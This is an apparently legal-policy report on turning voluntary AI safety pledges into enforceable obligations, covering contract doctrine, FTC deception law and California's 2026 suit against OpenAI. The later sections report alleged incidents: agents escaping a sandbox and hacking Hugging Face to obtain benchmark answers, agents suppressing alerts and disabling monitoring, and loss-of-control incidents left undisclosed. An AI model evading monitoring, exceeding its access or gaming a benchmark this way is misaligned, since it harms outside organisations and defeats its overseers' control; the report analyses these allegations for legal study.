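# Converting voluntary AI developer pledges into legally enforceable obligations

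## What AI companies have promised and what makes a promise binding

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish promises about how they will test those systems, protect them from theft and decide whether to release them. In this report, a pledge is a public promise that an AI developer makes about its own safety conduct without being legally required to make it. A developer that breaks a pledge may lose customers or goodwill, but it faces a legal penalty only if some body of law imposes one for the breach.

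In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California court, four months after the company's models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public of its safeguards while failing to follow its own internal policies. The allegations are unproven, and an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

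The state sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, rather than for breach of contract. Contract law would probably have given it little basis for a claim, because of what AI companies have promised and how they have promised it.

### The main kinds of pledge

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. They cover red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), sharing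 information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Under the reporting commitment, companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they had carried out.

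Where these commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, when the most advanced were GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

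The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

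*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, goes further than the White House list in one respect. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text also gives companies a possible way out, because their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and their reasons for it.

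Each Seoul company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework sets out which model capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Some companies already had one, including OpenAI, which adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared three early examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three developers committed to tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, to stronger protection of model weights as capabilities grow, and to conditions for halting development and deployment if their mitigations fell short. They said only that they intended to explore outside oversight.

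Frameworks matter most for enforcement because they are the most detailed pledges. A company writes its framework by itself, and nobody else is a party to it.

### Why a public announcement is usually not a contract

Courts enforce a contract because each side gave something to get something. Lawyers use the term "consideration" for the act, payment or return promise that the promisor asked for and received in exchange for its own promise. A promise without consideration is a promise to give a gift, and the promisor may generally back out before giving it.

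The distinction between a bargain and a conditional gift can be harsh. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, a nineteenth-century Alabama case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would give her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved some sixty miles with her children, but two years later he made her leave. The majority of the court held that his promise was "a mere gratuity", although one judge thought the trouble of moving was sufficient consideration. Samuel Williston, whose treatise on contracts American courts still cite, illustrated the same distinction with a kind man who tells a tramp to walk round the corner to a shop and buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The walk is a condition of receiving the gift, and no reasonable person would think the man wanted it in exchange for the coat. Williston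 suggested asking whether the act benefits the promisor. If it does, the promisor probably asked for it in exchange.

Someone suing over a safety pledge on this basis would have to show that she gave the developer something it had sought in return for the pledge. In the White House text, the government does not promise to do anything for the companies. A paying ChatGPT user has given OpenAI money for access to a product, so she would need to show that the safety framework was part of that deal.

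American courts have already considered a close analogue, the privacy policy on a company's website. After the September 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave NASA passengers' names, addresses and credit card numbers for security research, and passengers sued for breach of the airline's posted policy. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations*, Judge Hovland (2004) dismissed the claim on three grounds: broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, no plaintiff claimed to have read the policy, and none had alleged a loss resulting from the breach. The ruling is weaker authority than it looks because the plaintiffs never defended their contract claim and later abandoned it. Still, all three grounds would be obstacles for most people who might sue over an AI safety framework.

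A company can also disclaim contractual duties in the policy itself. A federal court in California held that Delta Air Lines owed a customer no contractual duty under its privacy policy because the policy expressly disclaimed any contract. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Do We Have a Contract?*, described that reasoning as the first of its kind and left open whether other courts would adopt it. The reasoning is not specific to privacy, and an AI developer could put the same disclaimer in a safety framework.

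**Promissory estoppel** is the main exception to the rule about consideration. It allows a court to enforce a promise that nobody gave anything in return for, because someone reasonably acted on it. The doctrine grew in part out of church subscriptions. A parishioner would pledge $100 towards a meeting house, the church would start building in reliance on such pledges, and judges were unwilling to let the parishioner withdraw. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the standard American formulation, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably have expected it to induce action, it did induce that action, and only enforcement can avoid injustice.

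The plaintiff in a safety case would need to have changed her position because of the pledge. A hospital that chose a developer's model because of a promise of outside testing, and then had to replace it when the testing did not happen, could begin to make a case. A member of the public who is merely put at risk by an untested model has not relied on the pledge. Even a successful plaintiff may recover only what she spent. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a would-be radio dealer who spends $1,150 preparing for a franchise he never receives recovers that sum but not the profit he expected.

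The promise must also be definite, and published policies tend to fail this test. *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc*, in the JOLT Digest, recounts how Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to take down fake profiles that a former boyfriend had posted of her. Yahoo assured her that it would, but the profiles stayed up. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out her negligence claim under the statute that shields internet services from liability for what their users post, but it treated her promissory estoppel claim differently, as Kachmar (2009) explained. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the trial court refused to dismiss that claim in December 2009, an early ruling that did not mean she had won.

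Susan Lloyd had no such personal assurance when she sued Facebook over harmful posts, so she relied on its published Community Standards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a statement that Facebook bars and removes harmful content was only "a general monitoring policy". Most safety frameworks resemble the Community Standards more than they resemble what Yahoo told Barnes. Conduct can sometimes help make vague statements enforceable, though. In *Harvey v. Dow*, a 2008 case also in the Open Casebook collection, a woman spent about $200,000 on a house on her parents' land after years of family talk that the land would one day be hers. The trial judge found the talk too vague to enforce, but Maine's highest court vacated the judgment, noting that his findings did not address what the parents had done beyond their general statements. By analogy, a developer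 whose staff explained its framework to a customer during a sale might be bound to more than the text alone would support.

**A third-party beneficiary** is someone outside a contract whom the parties meant to benefit and to give a right to performance. If a father pays a builder to repair his daughter's roof, the daughter may be able to sue the builder. The idea is attractive for safety pledges because most of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not parties to any agreement the developer signs.

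Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart to enforce a promise to monitor working conditions that they said it had made in its supply contracts with their employers. The contracts included a code of labour standards and said that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor compliance. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2009), Judge Gould, writing for the Ninth Circuit, read that sentence as reserving a right to inspect without creating a duty to do so, which left the workers with no promise to enforce. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contracts attached consequences to a supplier's failure to comply but none to Wal-Mart's failure to inspect.

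To use this theory against an AI developer, a plaintiff would need a contract between the developer and someone else, a promise by the developer in that contract (a power to act is not enough), and signs that both parties meant outsiders to be able to enforce the promise. The White House and Seoul documents do not obviously supply any of these. Both describe their commitments as voluntary, which is evidence against a contract.

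### What enforcement needs

Contract is only one way to enforce a pledge, and the cases above failed for different reasons. Enforcement by any route requires five things: a legal duty, wording specific enough to breach, a way to detect a breach, someone entitled to sue, and a remedy.

A company can be liable for a misleading promise even if it had no legal duty to keep it. Consumer-protection law forbids deception, meaning a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. A company can therefore break that law by misdescribing its conduct, even if it had no legal obligation to act as it described.

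The text has to be specific enough for a court to tell performance from breach. Under the White House commitments, it is much easier to tell whether a company has published a report with each major release than whether it has failed to "prioritize" research. The phrase "as appropriate", which leaves a company free not to act, appears four times in the Seoul text, including in the passages on testing during training and on the use of outside evaluations.

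Breaches are hard to detect because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. The Seoul companies promised to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Outsiders have sometimes learned of shortfalls through the press. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A company may also be unaware of its own breach. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

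Someone must also have the right to sue. Under many statutes, only a public body such as an attorney general can do so, unless the legislature has created a private right of action, which lets others sue. The court must also be able to order a useful remedy. Contract damages compensate for loss, so they do little for a plaintiff who complains that a company took a risk that has not yet caused harm. California has asked for civil penalties, the surrender of profits and an order that OpenAI change its practices.

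### The competing views

Views differ on how best to supply these five things. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, argued that consumer-protection law already covers safety pledges, and the California Attorney General is now acting on a similar view. California's SB 53 legally binds a frontier developer (a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to its own published policy if the developer's annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million. The European Commission favours a code of practice that companies sign and a regulator backs. The American, British and South Korean governments that negotiated the 2023 and 2024 commitments believed governments should secure pledges directly, which some would now do by formal agreement or contract. In cases about other kinds of promise, plaintiffs such as Barnes and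 the Wal-Mart suppliers' workers have argued that people harmed by a broken promise should be able to sue for themselves.

Some critics of all these routes want stronger law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, welcomed the Seoul commitments but told the UK government that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Other critics want less law, so that developers are freer to revise their safety practices as the technology changes.

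## The view that consumer-protection law already covers safety pledges

When the White House announced the first seven companies' commitments in July 2023, advocacy groups and some members of Congress welcomed them but asked for enforceable guardrails. The law firm Kelley Drye replied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could already enforce the commitments. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the company made it in a privacy policy, in a blog post or at a public event. On this argument, the companies were exposed to enforcement from the day the commitments were published, and Congress did not need to pass a new law.

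The firm conceded that many of the commitments were vague or concerned the future, and that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway. But it said the FTC could immediately enforce two of them: the commitment to test models, internally and externally, for a list of risks, and the commitment to report publicly on what systems can and cannot do. It also mattered that senior officials of each company had affirmed the principles at the White House, and that some companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, then posted commitments on their own websites. The firm added that the states have almost identical powers. California is now using its own against OpenAI.

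### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define deception. The FTC (1983) explained its interpretation in the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee. Under that interpretation, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it.

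The White House commitment on testing shows how the steps would apply to AI. The companies pledged to red-team new models, using both staff and outside testers, for risks including help with biological weapons and hacking. Suppose one of them leaves this commitment on its website and then releases a covered model that no outsider has tested.

The first step looks fairly easy to meet. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, and a broken promise can count as misleading. The FTC's examples include failing to perform promised services and failing to honour a warranty. It once found deception where a seller had not consistently met its guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery. The company's silence about the missing tests could also be a deceptive omission, because without that fact the commitment would mislead customers. An enforcer would have a simpler case if the company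 had announced at release that outside experts had tested the model. That would be a false statement about the past, which the company could not defend as an honest plan that later changed.

A company can also deceive by making a claim without evidence for it. Most objective advertising claims imply that the advertiser has evidence for them, so the FTC treats a claim that lacks a reasonable basis as deceptive. A developer that told customers its safeguards prevent misuse, without having tested them, could be liable for deception.

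At the second step, the FTC looks at a statement's net impression. A seller is liable if reasonable consumers could read the statement in two ways and one of them is false, and accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline. An ordinary reader would probably take the testing commitment to mean that outsiders examine a new model before its public release. Kelley Drye relied on the same principle to answer the point about wiggle room, since the FTC asks how an ordinary consumer, not a contracts lawyer, would understand a statement. That answer works best when a company makes a firm announcement and leaves the qualifications to a long document. It is less convincing when the promise itself is hedged, as with the pledge to "prioritize" research.

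The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning praise or aspiration so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. Whether a statement counts as puffery depends on context. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" lost its puffery defence because the phrase reinforced its other exaggerated claims. A developer's statement that it cares deeply about safety is probably puffery in isolation, but it could add to the impression left by more specific claims about testing.

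An enforcer does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, calls this well settled in his *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). A developer that sincerely meant to arrange outside testing but ran out of time could therefore still be liable. Evidence of intent does help at the third step, because the FTC presumes a claim is material if the seller knew it was false.

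The FTC also does not have to prove actual injury, as Fair noted in an outline of advertising law. In the FTC's view, injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept" because a consumer who would have chosen differently has been injured by losing that choice. Unlike a plaintiff seeking contract damages, an enforcer can therefore act on a broken testing pledge before the untested model has harmed anyone.

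### The privacy cases

The FTC developed its practice on broken promises largely through cases about website privacy policies, which no general federal law required companies to publish. The first, in 1998, was against GeoCities, a website that hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. The FTC alleged that GeoCities told people joining the site that it would not release "optional" details such as income and marital status without their permission, then disclosed them to outside marketers. GeoCities settled without admitting a violation and accepted a legally binding consent order, under which each later breach could cost it $11,000.

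The FTC's order bound only GeoCities. When the FTC made the order final, Commissioner Orson Swindle wrote separately that his support for its terms did not necessarily mean he would impose them on other websites. Deception cases are generally limited in this way, because each one holds a single company to its own statements, and the FTC cannot charge a company with breaking a promise it never made.

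The 2002 case against the drug maker Eli Lilly is closer to an AI safety pledge because it concerned a company's internal precautions. Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine, including the antidepressant Prozac. When it closed the service in 2001, an employee accidentally sent the announcement with all 669 subscribers' addresses visible to every recipient. The FTC argued that Lilly's privacy assurances implied it had taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and that its training and checks fell short. Lilly settled and agreed to set up a security programme. By the same reasoning, a developer that assures customers its models are secure would be claiming to have taken reasonable precautions, even if it never listed them.

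Other cases concerned voluntary schemes. Under the US-EU Safe Harbor, and later the Privacy Shield, American companies could certify that they followed certain privacy principles when handling Europeans' data, and the FTC pursued companies that falsely claimed membership. In 2014 it settled with twelve businesses that had allegedly let their certifications lapse while still advertising them. Kelley Drye cited these cases as precedent for enforcing the White House commitments. The precedent fits cases where a company falsely claims to follow a code. It is less useful for promises about future conduct, because most of the certification cases depended on whether a company was currently certified, which the FTC could check against a list. The FTC had also told European officials in advance that it would police the schemes, whereas the White House text gave it no such role.

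The 2012 case against Google came closer to enforcing the substance of a voluntary code. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings had the same effect as opting out of a tracking cookie (a small file that follows a person's browsing). The FTC alleged that Google then placed the cookie anyway, in many cases by bypassing those settings. A separate count concerned Google's statement that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, and complied with its code of conduct, which requires members to disclose how they collect data. The FTC alleged that the claim of compliance was false because Google had used the cookies without telling users, according to a court order that the FTC (2012) published.

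Google paid $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for breach of one of its orders, and a federal court approved the settlement in November 2012. The FTC could seek the penalty because Google was already under a 2011 consent order over its social network, Buzz. The FTC (2012) quoted a clause of that order forbidding Google to misrepresent its compliance with any privacy, security or other compliance programme "sponsored by the government or any other entity". Without such an order, the FTC can seldom obtain a fine for a first deception. Google denied any violation, and Commissioner Thomas Rosch dissented because he doubted that a settlement containing a denial of liability served the public interest.

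Kelley Drye acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. These settlements show what companies will accept to end a case, and they have shaped how the industry writes its policies, but they provide few rulings that a judge would have to follow if an AI developer contested a case in court.

The FTC has since applied the same approach to AI. Its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers about their data "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explained that the agency has become more cautious about AI under the Trump administration but still pursues false claims. In 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could have used to fake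 reviews, because it found no violation in merely offering a tool open to misuse. The same year, it finalised an order against Workado, which allegedly said that it had developed its detector of AI-written text on a broad range of material when it had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. Workado is the closer parallel to a safety pledge because the FTC challenged a statement about how a company had built its model, although that statement supported a claim about how well the product worked.

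### Kasky v. Nike and statements about a company's own conduct

A developer might answer that its safety framework contributes to a public debate and is not advertising. If a court agreed, the developer would have more protection for inaccurate statements. The First Amendment protects commercial speech (roughly, speech that promotes a sale) much less than political speech, and it does not protect false or misleading commercial speech at all.

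The leading case on statements of this kind came from California. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of relying on sweatshops in Asia. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying among other things that the workers who made its shoes were paid fairly and protected from abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, alleged that these statements were false and sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which at the time let anyone sue on the public's behalf.

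In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech. The majority considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike was a business addressing actual and potential customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The majority did not think it mattered that the claims also bore on a public controversy. The dissenting judges objected that the ruling would restrain Nike but leave its critics free to make mistaken claims.

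The United States Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Three months later, Nike settled with Kasky by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court determined whether Nike's statements were true. The California ruling still stands, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

Applied to AI, the ruling would cover a developer's factual statements to customers about how it tests and secures its models. A page that advises business customers on which model to buy and describes how each was tested fits all three of the court's factors. Evidence given to a legislature does not fit all three, nor does an argument that governments should regulate AI lightly. Safety frameworks are harder to classify because companies write them for regulators and researchers as well as customers.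 The FTC faces the same question at the federal level. It limited its policy statement (FTC 2016) to commercial speech and referred to factors from its case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which had published an advertisement in the style of an opinion piece about smoking and heart disease.

### Whether a customer would choose differently

Materiality is the hardest step for a pledge about catastrophic risk. If a badly tested model helps someone spread a disease, the victims will include people who use a competitor's chatbot or none. Customers who switch to a more careful developer barely reduce their own risk, so a company could argue that they choose on price and quality, not on its promises about biological weapons. It could add that few customers have ever opened a safety framework.

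The FTC's presumptions about materiality favour the enforcer. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not promote something unless it thought consumers were interested. It also considers claims material if they significantly involve health, safety or other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. The testing commitment seems to qualify on both grounds, but the company may offer evidence to rebut a presumption. It could point out that the safety cases concerned danger to the buyer, as with Firestone's tyres. It could also say that it made its promise to the White House for political reasons, so the FTC's reasoning about promotion does not apply.

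A good reply to the argument about self-interest is that the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. A shopper may care how a shoe was made even though this doesn't make the shoe any worse, and a customer may refuse to give money to a company that skips its tests even if her refusal protects nobody. Conduct other than buying also counts, such as how a customer uses the product.

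If a court rejected the presumptions, the enforcer would need evidence. The FTC accepts a reliable survey, credible testimony, or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature. A survey that asked paying customers whether they would cancel after learning of a broken testing pledge would be much more useful than a poll about AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone can hold both opinions and still pick the cheapest chatbot.

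Business customers may provide a stronger case. The FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, and it has protected business buyers before, including the small firms that Air AI allegedly misled about its products. A bank that lets an AI agent work inside its computer systems puts those systems at risk, so it has a direct interest in whether the developer tested that agent for hacking or for escaping its controls. Pledges about cybersecurity and control are therefore likely to pass the materiality test more easily than pledges about biological weapons, at least where the developer sells to businesses.

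Sayyed makes the fullest case for caution. He was commenting on an FTC proposal about hidden bias in AI outputs, but much of his reasoning also applies to safety pledges. He regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery. When a claim is only implied and its meaning is not clear on its face, he wants the FTC to show for each company, with surveys or similar evidence, that consumers understood the claim as alleged. The FTC would also have to prove, rather than assume, that the claim mattered to them. He also notes that the FTC hesitates to bring deception cases over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge, which describes many AI services.

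These objections would defeat a case built on a company's general reputation for caution, but they are much weaker against one built on a broken testing commitment. Sayyed accepts that ordinary deception law applies to an express, falsifiable claim about what an AI system can do, and a claim that outsiders tested a model is just as easy to prove false. His point about cheap products depends on customers being able to compare them, but users cannot tell from chatting with a model whether anyone tested its ability to help with biological weapons. On balance, an enforcer should be able to establish that a specific safety claim is material if the company uses it to sell its products. The outcome is uncertain for a promise that appears only in a technical framework, and none of the FTC cases described here settles it.

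### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC may now be preparing to test the argument. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The agency is looking at allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and at potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began after the companies' AI agents broke into outside systems in a series of incidents.

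On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for information. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to about 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials matters most for pledges, because in a deception case the FTC would compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The request does not prove that the FTC has chosen to allege deception. The agency could instead allege unfairness, which does not depend on a promise but requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

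On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

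## The state lawsuits against OpenAI over its safety statements

Several states have sued OpenAI while the FTC is still gathering evidence. Florida sued in June 2026, and at least eight states had cases against the company by the time California sued on 16 November, according to the Associated Press. These suits are the first large test of whether deception law covers an AI company's safety claims. All the allegations are unproven.

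California's suit is the most relevant to pledges because it concerns how OpenAI tests models internally, which much of a typical safety framework also covers. The other states are suing over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools with little human direction) on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox meant to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents got out, and Hugging Face's investigators believe they broke into its systems to look for the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the challenge. The agents used two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one that exposed stored credentials and another that let them run their own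 code. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face. California says there were about 700 agents. The agents opened five customer datasets that seemed to be linked to this or a similar benchmark, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing material. OpenAI later said that the main model involved was an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

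### The assurances that California calls misleading

California's deception case centres on two assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave customers and the public: that it monitored its models robustly, and that its sandboxes were strong enough to keep the models from breaking out and doing damage. The California Attorney General alleges that neither was true. Both assurances described OpenAI's existing practices rather than its plans.

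The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's own admissions help the state's case. After the attack, the company conceded that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Attorney General Rob Bonta noted in the complaint. The October report is weaker evidence, because the state would still have to show that the problem already existed when OpenAI gave its assurances.

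The assurance about sandboxes is harder to prove false. The agents' escape shows that the sandbox failed, but a company can take reasonable precautions and still suffer a breach. California therefore argues that OpenAI should have expected the failure. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards it uses in its public products, and kept testing despite evidence that its security could not contain them. The state also cites other intrusions, including one in June into an Australian government health statistics portal (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). That intrusion came before the Hugging Face attack, so it would be strong evidence if the state could show that OpenAI knew about it before the attack.

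The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is the allegation closest to a broken pledge, but breaking an unpublished rule does not by itself deceive anyone, so the state has to connect the rule to something OpenAI told the public. If OpenAI said that it tested models under strict control while its staff ignored the rules meant to provide that control, the breach would help show that the statement was misleading. The complaint's introduction does not name the policies, which could be private security rules, parts of the published Preparedness Framework, or both.

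California also objects to what OpenAI left out. The company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These incidents were not necessarily successful cyberattacks. The omission would be deceptive only if it made another OpenAI statement misleading, for example by suggesting that the 27 incidents were a complete list.

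In an account published on 26 August, OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments and spending more so that it could intervene more quickly when models misbehaved. California says that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. The delay looks bad given the August account, but "more isolated" and "more quickly" set no minimum standard, so one incident would not clearly show that OpenAI had broken its word.

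### The three prongs of the Unfair Competition Law

The state can win its UCL claim by proving that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The statute's language is deliberately broad, according to the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. As under the FTC's deception test, the Attorney General does not have to prove intent or show that a particular customer relied on OpenAI's statements. The fraud prong is the main way the UCL can penalise a misleading pledge.

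Under the unlawful prong, the state can usually treat a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition too. California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, and computer-crime laws forbid unauthorised access. But those laws generally require knowledge or intent, and OpenAI says it did not know what the agents were doing until Hugging Face told it.

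The unfair prong can cover conduct that breaks no other law and involves no false statement. In consumer cases, California courts have used several tests for unfairness, including whether a practice's harm outweighs its usefulness and whether it offends a policy already expressed in legislation. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's complaint about "deficient safety procedures", which would fit this prong even if OpenAI had never described those procedures.

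California could invoke SB 53, its law binding large frontier developers to their own published policies, through the UCL's unlawful prong. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and a nuisance statute, and NPR, the Associated Press and Xinhua did not mention SB 53 in their accounts of the claims. The state may still be relying on it, because a caption need not list every statute borrowed for a UCL claim. Alleging an SB 53 violation would help the state because it would not have to show that anyone was likely to be misled. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

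### The public-nuisance claim

California's second claim is public nuisance, which does not depend on a broken promise. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing enabled break-ins to outside systems. It also argues that the testing's benefits to society do not justify the danger to companies, public bodies and internet users. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance.

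A developer that had published no pledges could face the same nuisance claim. This is an advantage over deception law, which gives companies a reason to say less about safety. But a nuisance claim gives the court no promise to measure OpenAI's conduct against, so a judge would have to decide how much risk is acceptable in an AI experiment and what precautions are adequate. The state may also struggle to show that enough people are affected, because the known intrusions hit particular organisations and much of the wider danger California describes, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened.

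California could win on its nuisance claim or under the UCL's unfair prong without establishing that OpenAI's safety statements were deceptive. A win on those grounds would do little to settle whether pledges are enforceable. Even if the San Francisco trial court ruled on deception, other California courts would have to follow that ruling only if an appeals court upheld it in a published opinion.

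### OpenAI's reply and the defences open to it

OpenAI objects that other labs have the same problem, and says it has worked hard since July to understand and fix it. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions.

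Neither point is a good defence to the deception claim. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but this does not make OpenAI's description of its own monitoring more accurate. Repairs made in August also cannot correct a statement that misled people in June, although they might persuade a judge that a court order is no longer needed to change OpenAI's practices.

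The comparison with other labs helps OpenAI more against the unfairness and nuisance claims, where a court may ask what a careful developer would have done. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could quote Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state's answer is that OpenAI itself had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

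OpenAI will probably respond to the deception claim by first pointing to the exact wording of its statements. That wording could decide the claim, but the complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances instead of quoting them. If OpenAI wrote only that it used "appropriate safeguards", it could call the phrase an opinion or puffery, but if it told customers that staff reviewed every test run, a court could check that against the company's records. OpenAI could also argue that it has often written publicly about its models misbehaving, so no reasonable reader would have thought its controls were perfect. That argument is much weaker if OpenAI had evidence of actual escapes at the time, because a company can mislead people by warning that something might go wrong when it has reason to believe that it already has.

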